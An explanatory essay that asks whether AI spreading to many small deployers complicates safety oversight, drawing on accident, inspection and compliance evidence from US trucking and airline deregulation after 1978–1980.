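# Does the spread of AI to many small deployers make safety oversight harder? Evidence from trucking and airlines

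## What does the question mean, and why look at trucking and airlines?

Safety oversight of artificial intelligence means finding out how organisations use AI systems, setting rules for that use and making sure people follow them. It is simplest when a few large companies both build and run the systems, because a regulator then has few organisations to oversee. Cheaper models, and models that anyone can download, now let clinics, law offices, shops and town councils run AI in their own work. Such deployers may have no engineer or safety department. The question is what happens to oversight as the number of small deployers grows.

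Two American industries went through a similar change more than forty years ago. Until the late 1970s, federal agencies decided which airlines could fly between states and which trucking firms could carry much of the freight hauled for hire. Congress gave up most of that control in the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* and the *Motor Carrier Act of 1980*, but kept the safety rules. Thousands of small firms entered, and decades of accident and inspection records show what followed.

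### A clinic and its suppliers

A clinic with three doctors might buy a scheduling agent, a program that reads patients' messages, checks the calendar and books appointments without a receptionist. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The integrator is the software firm that sold the clinic the agent, which it built on another company's model. The company that trained the model is the model provider. The host, which runs the model on its computers, may be the model provider or a separate company that rents out machines.

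Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the actors under European law in much the same way. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the device company that put a ready-made model into the tool is an integrator. Teichmann adds the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further for a special purpose, and notes that one company can fill several roles at once. The scheme leaves out hosts, who matter for oversight because they own the machines and can switch them off.

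Suppose a patient writes in about chest pain and the agent offers an appointment in three weeks. The provider trained a model that missed the urgency. The integrator wrote the instructions about which messages should go to a human. The clinic decided that nobody needed to review the day's bookings. Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, and here several parties share control. The provider shapes the model, while the deployer decides who uses it, for which tasks and with what human checks. So a small office that no AI regulator knows about makes some of the decisions that matter most for safety.

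### Three ways for AI to spread

The number of deployers can grow while almost all AI use still runs through a few companies. Thousands of clinics might use the same online model, and every request then passes through the computers of its provider or host. That company can in principle keep records, notice a worrying pattern and close an account. But it doesn't learn what happens to patients afterward, such as a heart attack, and privacy terms may bar it from reading the messages it handles. If the clinics reach the model through an integrator, the provider may know only the integrator's account, so it could stop one reckless clinic only by cutting off every clinic the integrator serves. The integrator knows who its customers are and can act against a single clinic.

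When an operator downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, the provider receives no requests and cannot shut the model off. Teichmann notes that developers who release the weights give up direct control over later use, and that EU law relaxes some of their duties for that reason. If the operator rents its machines, the host can still end the rental, though it may know little about what the customer is running. If the model runs on the clinic's own computer, the only upstream party left is an integrator that still supplies updates, and a clinic that set up the model itself has no upstream party.

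Firms can also modify models. If a firm fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the modified model stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can still monitor it and shut it down. The provider can do neither if the firm fine-tunes a downloaded copy. In both cases, the provider's safety tests were run on a slightly different model from the one in use. Teichmann reports that it remains unclear at what point a firm that fine-tunes a model legally becomes a provider, with a provider's duties.

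Kembery (2024) explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* why the concentration of AI development had suited regulators. Few companies could afford the huge data centres needed to build the leading models, and large clusters of computers are hard to hide. Kembery expected small, hidden and open-weight models to weaken these advantages. This argument is about the companies that develop models, but the number of deployers can grow without any increase in developers. If new deployers use models online, the regulator still has a few large suppliers to talk to, but that may not be true if they download them.

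### What Congress removed and what it kept

Economic regulation controls who may enter a market, which routes they serve and what they charge. Safety regulation covers equipment, training, working hours and how firms operate. A government can drop one and keep the other, which was fairly easy in American transport because the two were already mostly the work of different agencies.

Economic regulation of trucking had been very tight. From 1935 a new carrier needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). According to Moore's *Trucking Deregulation*, a certificate was almost impossible to get between 1940 and 1980 if anyone opposed the application. Firms bought one another's operating rights instead, and by the 1970s some rights sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. These rights were tied to their original routes, so a carrier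 that held Cleveland to Buffalo and then bought Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to take goods from Cleveland to Pittsburgh by way of Buffalo.

Under the 1980 Act, an applicant still had to be "fit, willing, and able" to do the work. Wilson's *The Motor Carrier Act of 1980* (1981) explains that the big change was in the burden of proof. The applicant now needed only to show that its service would meet some public demand or need, and objectors had to prove that it would be inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity. An existing carrier's loss of business was no longer enough on its own to defeat an application. Congress also gave the ICC 180 days to abolish compulsory detours like the Buffalo one. Common carriers, which serve the general public, could raise or lower a rate by about 10% a year without the Commission challenging it as too high or too low.

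The airline law went further and took effect in stages. Federal control of domestic routes and fares dated from 1938, and the Civil Aeronautics Board had exercised it since 1940. The Board's power to judge whether a new domestic service suited the public convenience and necessity ended on 31 December 1981. Its power over domestic fares ended on 1 January 1983, and the Board closed two years later. In the meantime, airlines could add one route a year without review, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*.

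*Safe Skies for Tomorrow* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that none of this changed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) responsibility for commercial aviation safety. Congress wrote into the 1978 Act that it intended "no diminution" of the existing standard of safety. It also ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on accidents, violations of safety rules and the staff needed to enforce those rules.

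Most safety enforcement in trucking moved from the ICC to the Department of Transportation in 1967, according to *Trucking Deregulation* (1987) by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 1985 the ICC spent 241 staff-years on rates and entry and 4 on safety, so deregulation had little ICC safety work to disrupt. The 1980 Act also added a protection by requiring interstate trucks for hire to carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance, or $5 million for cargoes such as bulk explosives and poison gas, although the Secretary of Transportation could lower both figures for the first two years.

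### Many new firms under old safety rules

New firms entered both industries quickly after deregulation. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, report an increase of about 19,000 trucking firms since the Act. Moore counts more than 40,000 licensed carriers by 1990, well over twice the 1980 number. For airlines, Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, describes research on the years 1982 to 1985 that compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones, though a couple of the new airlines were older carriers that had returned from bankruptcy.

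These newcomers make the two industries a useful test. If small or inexperienced operators are harder to keep safe under a given set of rules, the newcomers should have worse safety records. Critics at the time were sure they would. According to Moses and Savage, they argued that thin profits would lead firms to skimp on maintenance and training, that price competition would produce schedules drivers could keep only by speeding or skipping rest, and that new firms would have inexperienced managers and old equipment. One could have the same worries about a clinic that buys the cheapest AI scheduling agent on the market and has nobody to check its work.

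AI had no entry licence to abolish. Cost and lack of expertise kept small organisations out, and those barriers fell without any action by Congress. But why small organisations entered makes little difference to a regulator who has to oversee ten thousand unfamiliar ones.

The test is not clean, partly because safety rules and enforcement also changed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gearing Up for Safety* (1988) reports that the 1980 Act left federal truck safety rules basically unchanged, but that their coverage gradually widened over the decade. A federal programme created in 1982 also helped 48 states build up their enforcement. Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short scheduled routes, are an even harder case because, as Savage reports, their safety rules had a major overhaul in 1978, the same year as deregulation. Aircraft with 30 seats or fewer then came under the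 lighter Part 135 of the federal rules, and larger ones under the stricter Part 121. The FAA also had to cope with budget limits and the mass firing of air traffic controllers after their 1981 strike.

National crash totals for trucking also mix the carriers that the 1980 Act affected with a far larger number that it did not. GAO cites a federal list of about 230,000 interstate carriers, of which some 189,000 were outside ICC regulation because they hauled only their own goods or carried exempt cargo such as farm produce. Comparing small firms with large ones, or new firms with old ones, under the same rules in the same years avoids much of this problem.

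### Counting the harm

"Harder to oversee" could mean several things, so it helps to judge four outcomes separately. Incidents are harms, such as crashes or a patient with chest pain being told to wait three weeks. Compliance is whether operators follow the rules, whether or not anyone is harmed. Liability is who pays afterwards and whether they have the money, a problem that compulsory insurance addresses. Enforceability is whether a regulator, with the staff it has, can find the operators who break the rules and make them stop. The yearly reports that Congress ordered in 1978 covered all of these except liability.

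An industry can have a good safety record despite weak enforcement, at least for a while. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) reported that American airlines had a lower accident rate than foreign ones, but it also faulted the FAA for failing to keep its standards current or to ensure through inspection that airlines followed them. Another GAO audit found that the industry's rapid growth after 1978 had increased the burden on the FAA's inspection programme.

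An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced them. The choice of unit can change the answer. Most of the danger in flying comes at takeoff and landing, so the Office of Technology Assessment treats a 2,000-mile flight as about as risky as a 200-mile one, which makes departures a sensible unit alongside miles. Savage found that airline deaths per passenger-mile kept falling after deregulation while accidents per departure levelled off, partly because the average journey had grown longer. For a scheduling agent, one might count messages handled or appointments booked, and a clinic whose patients write often but rarely book would look safer per message than per appointment. Trends are also harder to detect when incidents are rare. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted roughly five years of data or more before inferring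 a trend from fatality rates.

The overall rate for an industry is a weighted average. Divide the operators into groups, and let *s* stand for each group's share of all activity and *r* for its incident rate. The overall rate *R* is then

*R* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

Multiplying a group's incident rate by its share of activity gives that group's incidents divided by the whole industry's activity. Adding these products across all groups gives all incidents divided by all activity. The shares add up to one and must measure activity in the same unit as the rates.

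Moses and Savage supply rough figures to try this on. In the 1980s commuter airlines accounted for less than 10% of airline trips and had about three times the accident rate of the large jet carriers. Set the jet rate at 1 and round the commuter share up to a tenth:

*R* = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2

If the commuter share doubles while every airline flies exactly as before, *R* rises by about 17%, to (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4, solely because the mix has changed. If the commuter airlines then improve, so that their rate falls from 3 to 2, *R* drops back to 1.2, and anyone who watched only *R* would conclude that nothing had happened.

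The change in *R* is exactly the sum of the two effects. The effect of shifting shares is each group's change in share times its average rate over the period, summed over the groups. The effect of changing rates is each group's change in rate times its average share, summed the same way. In the example, the shift towards commuter airlines adds 0.15 to *R* and their improvement subtracts 0.15.

This distinction affects what a regulator should do. If the mix is to blame, the regulator should look at the group with the high rate and at whoever admits, hires or supplies it. If rates are rising within groups, operators are changing their behaviour, possibly including established ones. For example, an old carrier that goes longer between maintenance checks to match a newcomer's prices raises the rate for large firms too. Someone comparing small and large firms that year could find the gap no wider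 than before and miss the increase in both groups.

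## Did trucking become more dangerous when many small firms entered?

American trucks are in far fewer fatal crashes per mile than in the 1970s. But a study of 75,000 trucking firms found that small carriers crash more often per mile than large ones, and some studies found the same for new carriers. Both can be true because the national rate also depends on the mix of firms.

### How many firms entered

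The number of general freight carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 30,481 at the end of 1984. These Department of Transportation figures appear in *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* (1986), a pamphlet from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wanted deregulation to go further. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* cites a count of 36,948 for 1986, double the 1980 total. Closures also increased, and the Heritage Foundation reports that 549 intercity trucking companies closed in 1984, up from 67 in 1979.

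The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck and bus safety, had 787,189 active carriers on record in December 2023. More than half of them ran a single vehicle, according to FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025).

| Vehicles | Carriers | Share of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 418,526 | 53% |
| 2 | 123,353 | 16% |
| 3 to 10 | 168,507 | 21% |
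| 11 to 100 | 56,715 | 7% |
| More than 100 | 5,062 | 0.6% |
| None or not reported | 15,026 | 2% |

This total is not comparable with the 1980 figure of 18,045, because it includes bus companies, firms that haul only their own goods, and carriers of cargo that the ICC never regulated. The closest match from the 1980s is the federal list of about 230,000 interstate carriers that GAO cited, and the number has more than tripled since. Much of the growth is recent. The number of one-vehicle carriers rose from 289,408 in 2019 to 445,673 in 2022, then dipped in 2023.

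Small carriers make up most trucking firms but do a much smaller share of the driving. Carriers with one vehicle own under 8% of the 5.4 million vehicles in FMCSA's records. Carriers with ten vehicles or fewer make up 90% of firms but own between 22% and 43% of the vehicles (the size bands are too wide for a closer estimate). An inspector therefore has mostly small carriers to visit, but their effect on the national crash rate is limited by their much smaller share of miles.

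### What happened to the national crash rate

The rate of fatal truck crashes fell 77%, from 4.58 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009, according to Corsi's *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation* (2012). The injury crash rate fell almost as much, from 74.6 per 100 million miles in 1989 to 17.8 in 2009. The fatal crash rate has since risen, but in 2022 it was still about a third of its 1975 level. FMCSA counted 5,476 fatal crashes involving large trucks and buses that year over about 350 billion miles, or 1.6 per 100 million. Buses drove only about 5% of those miles, so they can't account for much of the increase.

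Accident figures from the first years after the Act were less reassuring. According to a Heritage Foundation pamphlet, the truck accident rate rose by about 18% in 1984, the largest increase since 1967, and people began to call for the ICC to regulate trucking again. The foundation responded that the rate had barely changed in the first three years of deregulation. That is a fair point, but new firms were still entering the industry then.

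The long decline in the fatal truck crash rate that Corsi reports doesn't show whether deregulation helped or hurt safety, because too much else changed. The grants for roadside inspection came in 1982, two years after the Act. In 1984 Congress ordered safety reviews of interstate carriers and pressed the states to raise the drinking age to 21, and in 1986 it set national standards for truck drivers' licences. Antilock brakes on new trucks and airbags in cars came later. Most of the people who die in truck crashes are in the other vehicle, so safer cars and less drunk driving lower the rate even if trucking itself gets no safer.

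Comparing trucks with other vehicles helps account for changes that affected everyone on the road, such as changes to roads or drink-driving laws. Traynor's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, found that the Act improved the safety record of trucks relative to that of other vehicles. The comparison is less effective at accounting for changes that affected only trucks, such as roadside inspections.

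Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, argued that earlier work had focused too narrowly on whether lower freight rates made firms spend less on safety. Deregulation also changed the routes trucks could take and the total distance firms drove. A carrier that no longer has to send Cleveland freight to Pittsburgh by way of Buffalo drives fewer miles for each load, so it has fewer chances to crash even if its drivers are no more careful. Crashes per mile don't measure this benefit. But cheaper trucking can also put more freight on the road. Traynor and McCarthy fitted their model to accident data and concluded that deregulation had not made the highways more dangerous and may have made them safer.

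Alexander thought theory alone couldn't settle whether new firms made trucking more dangerous. New drivers might lack practice on crowded roads, and owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, might save money on upkeep. But owners also need their loads to arrive safely if they want to keep getting business. Drivers will also accept somewhat lower pay for safer work, so a company that trains its drivers well or buys better equipment recovers part of the cost. Alexander also objected to simple comparisons of national rates across years, since they can't show which economic or legal changes moved the rates.

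These before-and-after studies suggest that the changes as a whole did not make trucking more dangerous. But none of the studies separates small firms from large ones, so they don't show whether the newcomers were as safe as the firms they competed with.

### Are small carriers less safe than large ones?

The best-known evidence comes from the safety reviews that Congress ordered in 1984. Federal and state inspectors visited carriers' offices, looked through their records and asked managers about mileage and crashes. Leon Moses and Ian Savage obtained the results for some 75,000 firms. In a 1994 paper, which Savage summarises in *Empirical Research on Truck Safety*, they found that crash rates fall as firms get bigger and that the largest firms have about half the crash rate of the smallest.

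An earlier analysis of the same records found a much gentler slope. Moses and Savage (1993), in *Characteristics of Motor Carriers of Hazardous Materials*, used a model in which a firm's expected number of crashes depends on its yearly mileage *M* as follows:

expected crashes = *C* × *M*ᵇ

Here *C* stands for everything else about the firm, such as its cargo and whether it hauls for hire. If *b* equals 1, crashes rise in proportion to miles and size doesn't affect the crash rate. Dividing both sides by *M* gives the crash rate, *C* × *M*ᵇ⁻¹, which falls with size whenever *b* is below 1. Moses and Savage estimated *b* at 0.963 for all carriers. A firm that drives ten times as far as another would then have a crash rate about 8% lower, and one that drives a thousand times as far would have a rate about 23% lower. These are real differences, but much smaller than a half. The 1994 paper used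 a different kind of regression, and the two results differ enough that both should be treated as rough estimates.

*CSA's crash flaw*, an analysis by the trade magazine Commercial Carrier Journal of two years of federal data from late 2010 onwards, found a different pattern. Fleets of 2 to 15 trucks had the highest crash rates per million miles. Carriers with one truck had the lowest rates, and the largest fleets had rates well above those. The magazine's explanation is that someone with one truck often has their life savings in it and manages only themselves. Once the owner hires drivers, someone has to screen and supervise them, and a fleet of ten often has no full-time manager, let alone a safety director.

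The two findings may be closer than they look. The formula that Moses and Savage used in 1993 only allows the crash rate to rise steadily or fall steadily with firm size. If the true rate rises as firms grow from one truck to a dozen and then falls, the formula will show a gentle slope and miss the peak.

Some evidence also suggests that large fleets crash more. The Institute for Transportation's *A Firm Size and Safety Performance Profile* (2014) reports 0.0218 crashes per truck for one-truck carriers and 0.0366 for carriers with 91 or more. But these rates don't account for miles driven, and a big company can keep a truck on the road for far more of the year than a farmer who needs one at harvest. The sample also includes 778,367 one-truck firms, which is more than all the active carriers of any size that FMCSA counted at the end of 2021. Many of those one-truck firms had probably stopped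 operating, which would lower the group's crash rate.

One-truck carriers break more rules than large fleets, but whether they also crash more is in dispute. Roadside inspectors can order a driver or vehicle "out of service" until someone fixes a serious violation. The Institute for Transportation found that 8.6% of driver inspections at one-truck carriers led to such an order, compared with 3.1% at the largest carriers. For vehicle inspections, the figures were 27% and 15%.

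### Are new carriers less safe than experienced ones?

In 1988, business-school professors Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara used federal safety reviews to compare carriers by the date of their first ICC certificate. Carriers first certified in 1985 or later had 0.81 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 0.62 for those certified from July 1980 to the end of 1984 and 0.55 for those certified before the Act. The figures appear in *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998), by the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre. Only 17% of the newest carriers had an effective system for controlling drivers' working hours, against 37% of the oldest. Corsi and Fanara called the pattern a "safety learning curve" and recommended that new carriers show they had a risk-management programme before the ICC let them into the industry.

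Comparing old and new firms at one moment can't show that firms become safer with experience. Even if every carrier kept the same crash rate for life, old firms would look safer than new ones if the reckless carriers went out of business sooner. With hundreds of closures a year, this is plausible, and it affects the remedy. Training helps a firm that is learning but does little about one that was never going to be careful, which a regulator would have to screen out before it starts operating.

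The Volpe Center had trouble repeating the result. Its first attempt, in 1995, found that crash rates fell with carrier age, but the Center's *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000) reports two errors in that work. The researchers had counted only preventable crashes, and they had mixed data from before and after a change in the federal definition of a crash. The 1998 study corrected both errors, using 23,575 reviews, and the decline with age nearly disappeared. The Federal Highway Administration's *New Entrant Safety Research*, a brief on the results, gives 0.758 crashes per million miles for carriers one to three years old and 0.673 for those past eight years, with the highest rate, 0.818, at five to six years. The youngest group's rate was about 13% higher than the oldest group's, compared with a 47% gap in Corsi and Fanara's results.

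Bad data on firms' ages may have hidden part of the difference in safety between new and established carriers. The Volpe Center calculated a carrier's age from the date it entered the federal register, then surveyed carriers to check. About 44% of the firms that hauled their own goods had been running trucks for more than ten years before they entered the register. Counting these experienced firms as new entrants would make new entrants look safer than they were. Many of the firms said they had never thought of themselves as motor carriers. They were contractors, manufacturers or shops that happened to own large trucks. Similarly, a clinic with a scheduling agent is unlikely to think of itself as an AI deployer.

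New carriers comply less well than older ones, but by a factor of at most about two when violations are counted per review. The same study's published rates imply a factor of 39, with 128.8 serious safety-management violations per 1,000 drivers in a carrier's first year and 3.3 among carriers more than ten years old. Dividing by drivers exaggerates the change because the youngest firms in the sample had about 4 drivers each and the oldest about 70, and a firm with no drug-testing programme, for example, commits one violation however many drivers it has. Dividing the Volpe Center's totals by the number of reviews instead gives 0.52 such violations per review in the first year and 0.23 after ten years. Patterns of repeated lesser violations fell only from 0.84 per review to 0.68.

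Wright (2000), in *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat*, ranked carriers by crash rate using FMCSA's scoring system, which scored only carriers that had already had at least two crashes. Among the carriers scored, 47.7% of new ones were in the worst quarter, compared with 23.7% of experienced ones. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study Shows Safety "Learning Curve" for New Carriers* (2000) incorrectly reported this as nearly half of all new carriers.

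That rule biases the ranking against small firms. A one-truck carrier that has crashed twice in 150,000 miles has a rate of 13 crashes per million miles, about 20 times the average. Most one-truck carriers have had no crashes, so they get no score. A company with fifty trucks will usually have the two crashes needed for a score even if its crash rate is normal. Most new carriers have only one or two trucks, so a large share of those with scores would land in the worst quarter even if new carriers drove as safely as everyone else. When FMCSA later used the study to justify stricter rules for new carriers, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association called the study "scientifically challenged" (McNally, *FMCSA's New-Carrier Program Criticized*). The association had an interest in the outcome, but its criticism was sound as far as the crash ranking goes.

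Wright's other results are more reliable. New carriers also did worse on roadside inspections of drivers, where scores don't depend on a firm having crashed. About 52% of new carriers were in the worst quarter, compared with 25% of experienced ones.

More recent figures don't settle the question either. *New Entrant Analysis*, an FMCSA presentation (Burrill 2023), lists the share of all large truck and bus crashes that involved carriers registered in each year. The 247,931 carriers that registered in 2021 were involved in 2.0% of that year's crashes. Those that registered in 2018 were involved in 1.3% of crashes in 2018 and 3.2% in 2019. At least some of that increase is to be expected, because carriers register throughout the year and so drive for only part of their first one.

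These are shares of crashes, and to turn a share into a comparison of risk one needs the share of miles as well:

group's crash rate ÷ average crash rate = group's share of crashes ÷ group's share of miles

Burrill's table doesn't include mileage, so it can't show whether the carriers that entered in 2021 had a higher or lower crash rate than average. Their rate was twice the average if they drove 1% of all miles that year, but half the average if they drove 4%. A comparison with similar experienced carriers was planned for the following summer.

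### How the national rate can fall while small firms stay riskier

Suppose large firms have 0.5 crashes per million miles and small firms have 1.0, which is the two-to-one gap of the 1994 paper. At first, small firms drive 20% of all miles, so the overall rate is:

*R* = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1.0) = 0.60

Entry then becomes easy and the small firms' share doubles to 40%, while every firm drives exactly as it did before:

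*R* = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 1.0) = 0.70

The rate has gone up by 17%. Now let better brakes, more roadside inspections and fewer drunk motorists cut the crash rate of both groups by 30%, to 0.35 and 0.70:

*R* = (0.6 × 0.35) + (0.4 × 0.70) = 0.49

The crash rate fell from 0.60 to 0.49 per million miles, though small firms still have twice the crash rate of large ones. Defenders of deregulation can cite this drop, but critics can reply that the same improvements would have brought the rate down to 0.42 without the shift towards small firms. Over 100 billion miles, that difference amounts to 7,000 crashes, which a graph of the national rate would not show.

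A cut of only about 14% in both groups' rates would hide a shift like this, bringing 0.70 back down to 0.60. Corsi's 77% fall in fatal crashes is several times larger, so it is poor evidence that the newcomers did no harm.

The harm can also be overstated. If we replace the two-to-one gap with the 23% gap from the 1993 model, the same doubling of small firms' share raises the national rate by less than 6%. Carriers with ten vehicles or fewer could plausibly have risen to 40% of miles, given how many vehicles they own today, but the size of the actual shift after 1980 is much less certain. The example also leaves out any established carriers that cut corners to match the newcomers' prices.

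### Is size really the cause?

Small firms are often new, and new firms are nearly always small, so a study that looks at only size or only age can easily pick up the effect of the other. Moses and Savage tried to separate the two for the 13,498 carriers in their data that hauled hazardous materials. After controlling for size, cargo and type of operation, they found that years since incorporation made no difference to a firm's rate of reportable crashes, while the rate of deaths and injuries was 22% higher for a thirty-year-old firm than for a newly incorporated one. Moses and Savage found this odd and attributed it partly to the correlation between age and size. They also had only incorporation dates, and many firms operate for years before they incorporate. Still, the result counts against inexperience as the main explanation, at least in this part of the industry.

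Crash rates also vary with cargo and type of business. In Savage's summary, companies that haul their own goods have crash rates 20% lower than carriers for hire, presumably because they own the cargo. Carriers of general freight have rates about 10% higher than for-hire firms that specialise. Differences in cargo don't explain why large firms have lower crash rates, and they may hide some of the effect of size. Carriers of hazardous materials crash more often than comparable firms that don't haul such goods, and they are on average five times as large as other carriers.

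Critics of deregulation worried most about financial pressure, but the evidence that it made trucking less safe is thinner. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* describes a dramatic drop in drivers' pay and working conditions as competition increased and unions lost ground. Economists at first attributed the drop in pay to the end of monopoly wages, but later research suggested that much of the old premium had been a reward for skill and experience. If so, firms that paid less may have been hiring less able drivers. *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates* suggests that union contracts would stop some struggling carriers from cutting back on safety, so the same losses could lead to more crashes at one firm than at another. In 2012, Corsi still listed the link between low profits and poor safety as an open question. Financial pressure would also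 affect old and large carriers, so it is a better explanation for a general rise in crash rates than for a gap between small and large firms.

The accident records may also be wrong. Moses and Savage call truck accident data "notoriously unreliable", since the national database of the time relied on carriers to report their own crashes. They trusted their own figures more because inspectors had questioned managers in person. The audits offer little evidence that small firms keep worse records and forget more crashes, which would make the true gap wider than the measured one. Hazardous-materials carriers, which were larger on average, failed the question about accident reporting slightly more often than other carriers (9.4% versus 7.9%).

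Firm size is probably a proxy for how well a firm manages safety. Savage reports that the safest firms keep records of their crashes, investigate them, and discipline or retrain the drivers, and that firms that enforce the limits on driving hours are also safer. A company with 500 trucks can pay someone to do this work full-time, while in a firm with eight trucks it falls to the owner, who may also be answering the phone and driving one of the trucks.

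One crash shows what can happen when nobody checks whether new carriers are fit to operate. According to EHS Today's *NTSB: New Carriers Should Demonstrate Safety Fitness*, an inexperienced driver impaired by cocaine pulled an unlit semitrailer onto a fast interstate far too slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed poor supervision by the carrier, DelCar Trucking, and faulted the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's handling of new entrants. The agency asked new carriers to certify that they were fit to operate but had no way to verify their answers.

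FMCSA could also have learned little from most small carriers' crash records. Carriers of ordinary cargo in Moses and Savage's data averaged 0.63 reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a truck driven 100,000 miles a year has one such crash about every sixteen years. A one-truck carrier with twice the average risk would still have one only about every eight years.

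## What happened when small airlines replaced large ones?

In the early 1980s, a passenger boarding a commuter flight was about three times as likely to die as one boarding a flight on a large jet airline. Most of that gap had closed by the mid-1990s. A small airline, like a small trucking firm, can go for years without a serious accident, so the evidence comes from groups of airlines. The airline evidence is still better than the evidence on trucking, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates each airline accident and records its causes.

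### How commuter airlines took over

Before deregulation, the Civil Aeronautics Board made airlines keep flying to many small communities at a loss. Local service airlines did much of this flying. The Board had first licensed them in 1944 to connect smaller places, and they had since bought jets. After 1978 they could move those jets to longer and busier routes. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, identified 55 communities where commuter airlines, mostly flying propeller planes, replaced jet service between 1978 and 1986.

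On 60 routes from these communities, the average number of flights per weekday rose from 2.88 to 6.29 with the new service. The average number of stops on flights to the nearest big airport fell from 0.59 to 0.30. The large airlines were reorganising their networks around such hubs, where passengers from many small places could change planes.

Many towns disliked the change anyway. *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012) recalls that communities saw service by a large airline as a mark of status, and that some opponents used fears about commuter safety to argue for repeal. The fears had some basis. In 1980 the head of the FAA told a meeting of commuter airlines that their safety record was "unacceptable" no matter how one manipulated the statistics.

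### How much riskier were the commuter airlines?

Oster and Zorn measured airline safety in deaths per million passengers boarding, because the average jet flight was six times as long as the average commuter flight and the extra miles of cruising add little risk. Critics often quoted deaths per passenger-mile, which made commuter airlines look 10 to 30 times as dangerous as jets. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) uses Oster and Zorn's figures for 1979 to 1985 to work out how much risk the switch from jets to commuter airlines added for someone in a small town.

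Commuter airlines had 1.27 deaths per million passengers, 3.3 times the rate of 0.38 for the largest jet airlines. But the smallest commuter airlines rarely replaced jets. On 55 of the 60 routes, the replacement was either one of the 20 largest commuter airlines or one of the 50 largest that had a marketing alliance with a major airline. The 20 largest had 0.67 deaths per million passengers, about 1.8 times the rate for the largest jet airlines.

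The last step is to count takeoffs. A jet trip with 0.59 stops on average involves 1.59 takeoffs, and a commuter trip with 0.30 stops involves 1.30:

jet airline: 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths per million trips

large commuter airline: 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths per million trips

So the commuter trip was about 44% riskier, or one extra death per 3.7 million trips. Both figures probably overstate the extra risk a little. The original rates already include some of the risk from stops, because a passenger who stays on board through a stop counts as boarding only once.

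The choice of jet airline matters much more. Rose's 0.38 is for the trunk airlines, the big carriers that flew the main routes, but local service airlines had served 45 of the 60 routes. Oster and Zorn put the local service airlines' death rate at 0.65 per million passengers in 1970 to 1978 and 0.01 in 1979 to 1985. With the earlier figure, the jet trip comes out at 1.03 deaths per million and the commuter airlines look safer, while with the later figure the commuter airlines look more than 50 times as dangerous as the jets. The local service airlines had a few bad crashes in the first period and almost none in the second. They surely didn't become 65 times safer between the two, so the trunk figure is a reasonable compromise.

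Size made a much bigger difference among commuter airlines than it did in trucking. Oster gives these passenger deaths per million boardings:

| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 21st to 50th | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All smaller ones | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| Whole industry | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

From 1979 to 1985, the smallest airlines had six times the death rate of the 20 largest. Oster and Zorn suggest that bigger airlines can afford specialist mechanics and a larger stock of spare parts. The smallest airlines were also the most likely to fly planes with piston engines, which have more moving parts and are harder to maintain. But engines don't fully explain the gap, because the smallest airlines also had far more deaths from pilot error and bad weather.

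### Did new jet airlines crash more often?

Deregulation also let in new airlines that flew jets like those of the established airlines. Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, and Mary Higgins, a Pentagon analyst, estimated a passenger's risk of dying on a flight with each group between 1979 and 1986. Rose reports their results as 1 in 11.8 million for the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 for 19 new ones, nearly 14 times as high. For all the airlines together, the risk was 1 in 7.4 million. Barnett and Higgins concluded that deregulation had made the average jet flight about 60% more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Their figures imply that the new airlines accounted for only about 5% of flights but 40% of the risk.

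McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, pointed out that this result rests on three fatal accidents. McKenzie also questioned the assumption that the established airlines would have been just as safe without deregulation, since their rapid growth after 1978 gave them more experience. The second objection is speculative, but the first is serious. Oster and Zorn found 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures for new jet airlines and 0.22 for the trunk airlines. At the trunk rate, the new airlines would have had about one fatal accident instead of three. If they had been as safe as the trunks, three or more would have happened by chance about 4% of the time. For two or more, the figure is 17%, so with one crash fewer, few people would have considered the difference important.

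Studies that counted all accidents, including minor ones, mostly found no difference between new and established airlines. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler examined 1982 to 1985 and found no significant gap in accident rates and weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Evans studied 105 airlines and found that new ones had less than half the accident rate of established ones after adjusting for other differences. Evans suggested that regulators watched newly certified airlines more closely, though the number of FAA inspectors per airline was falling at the time.

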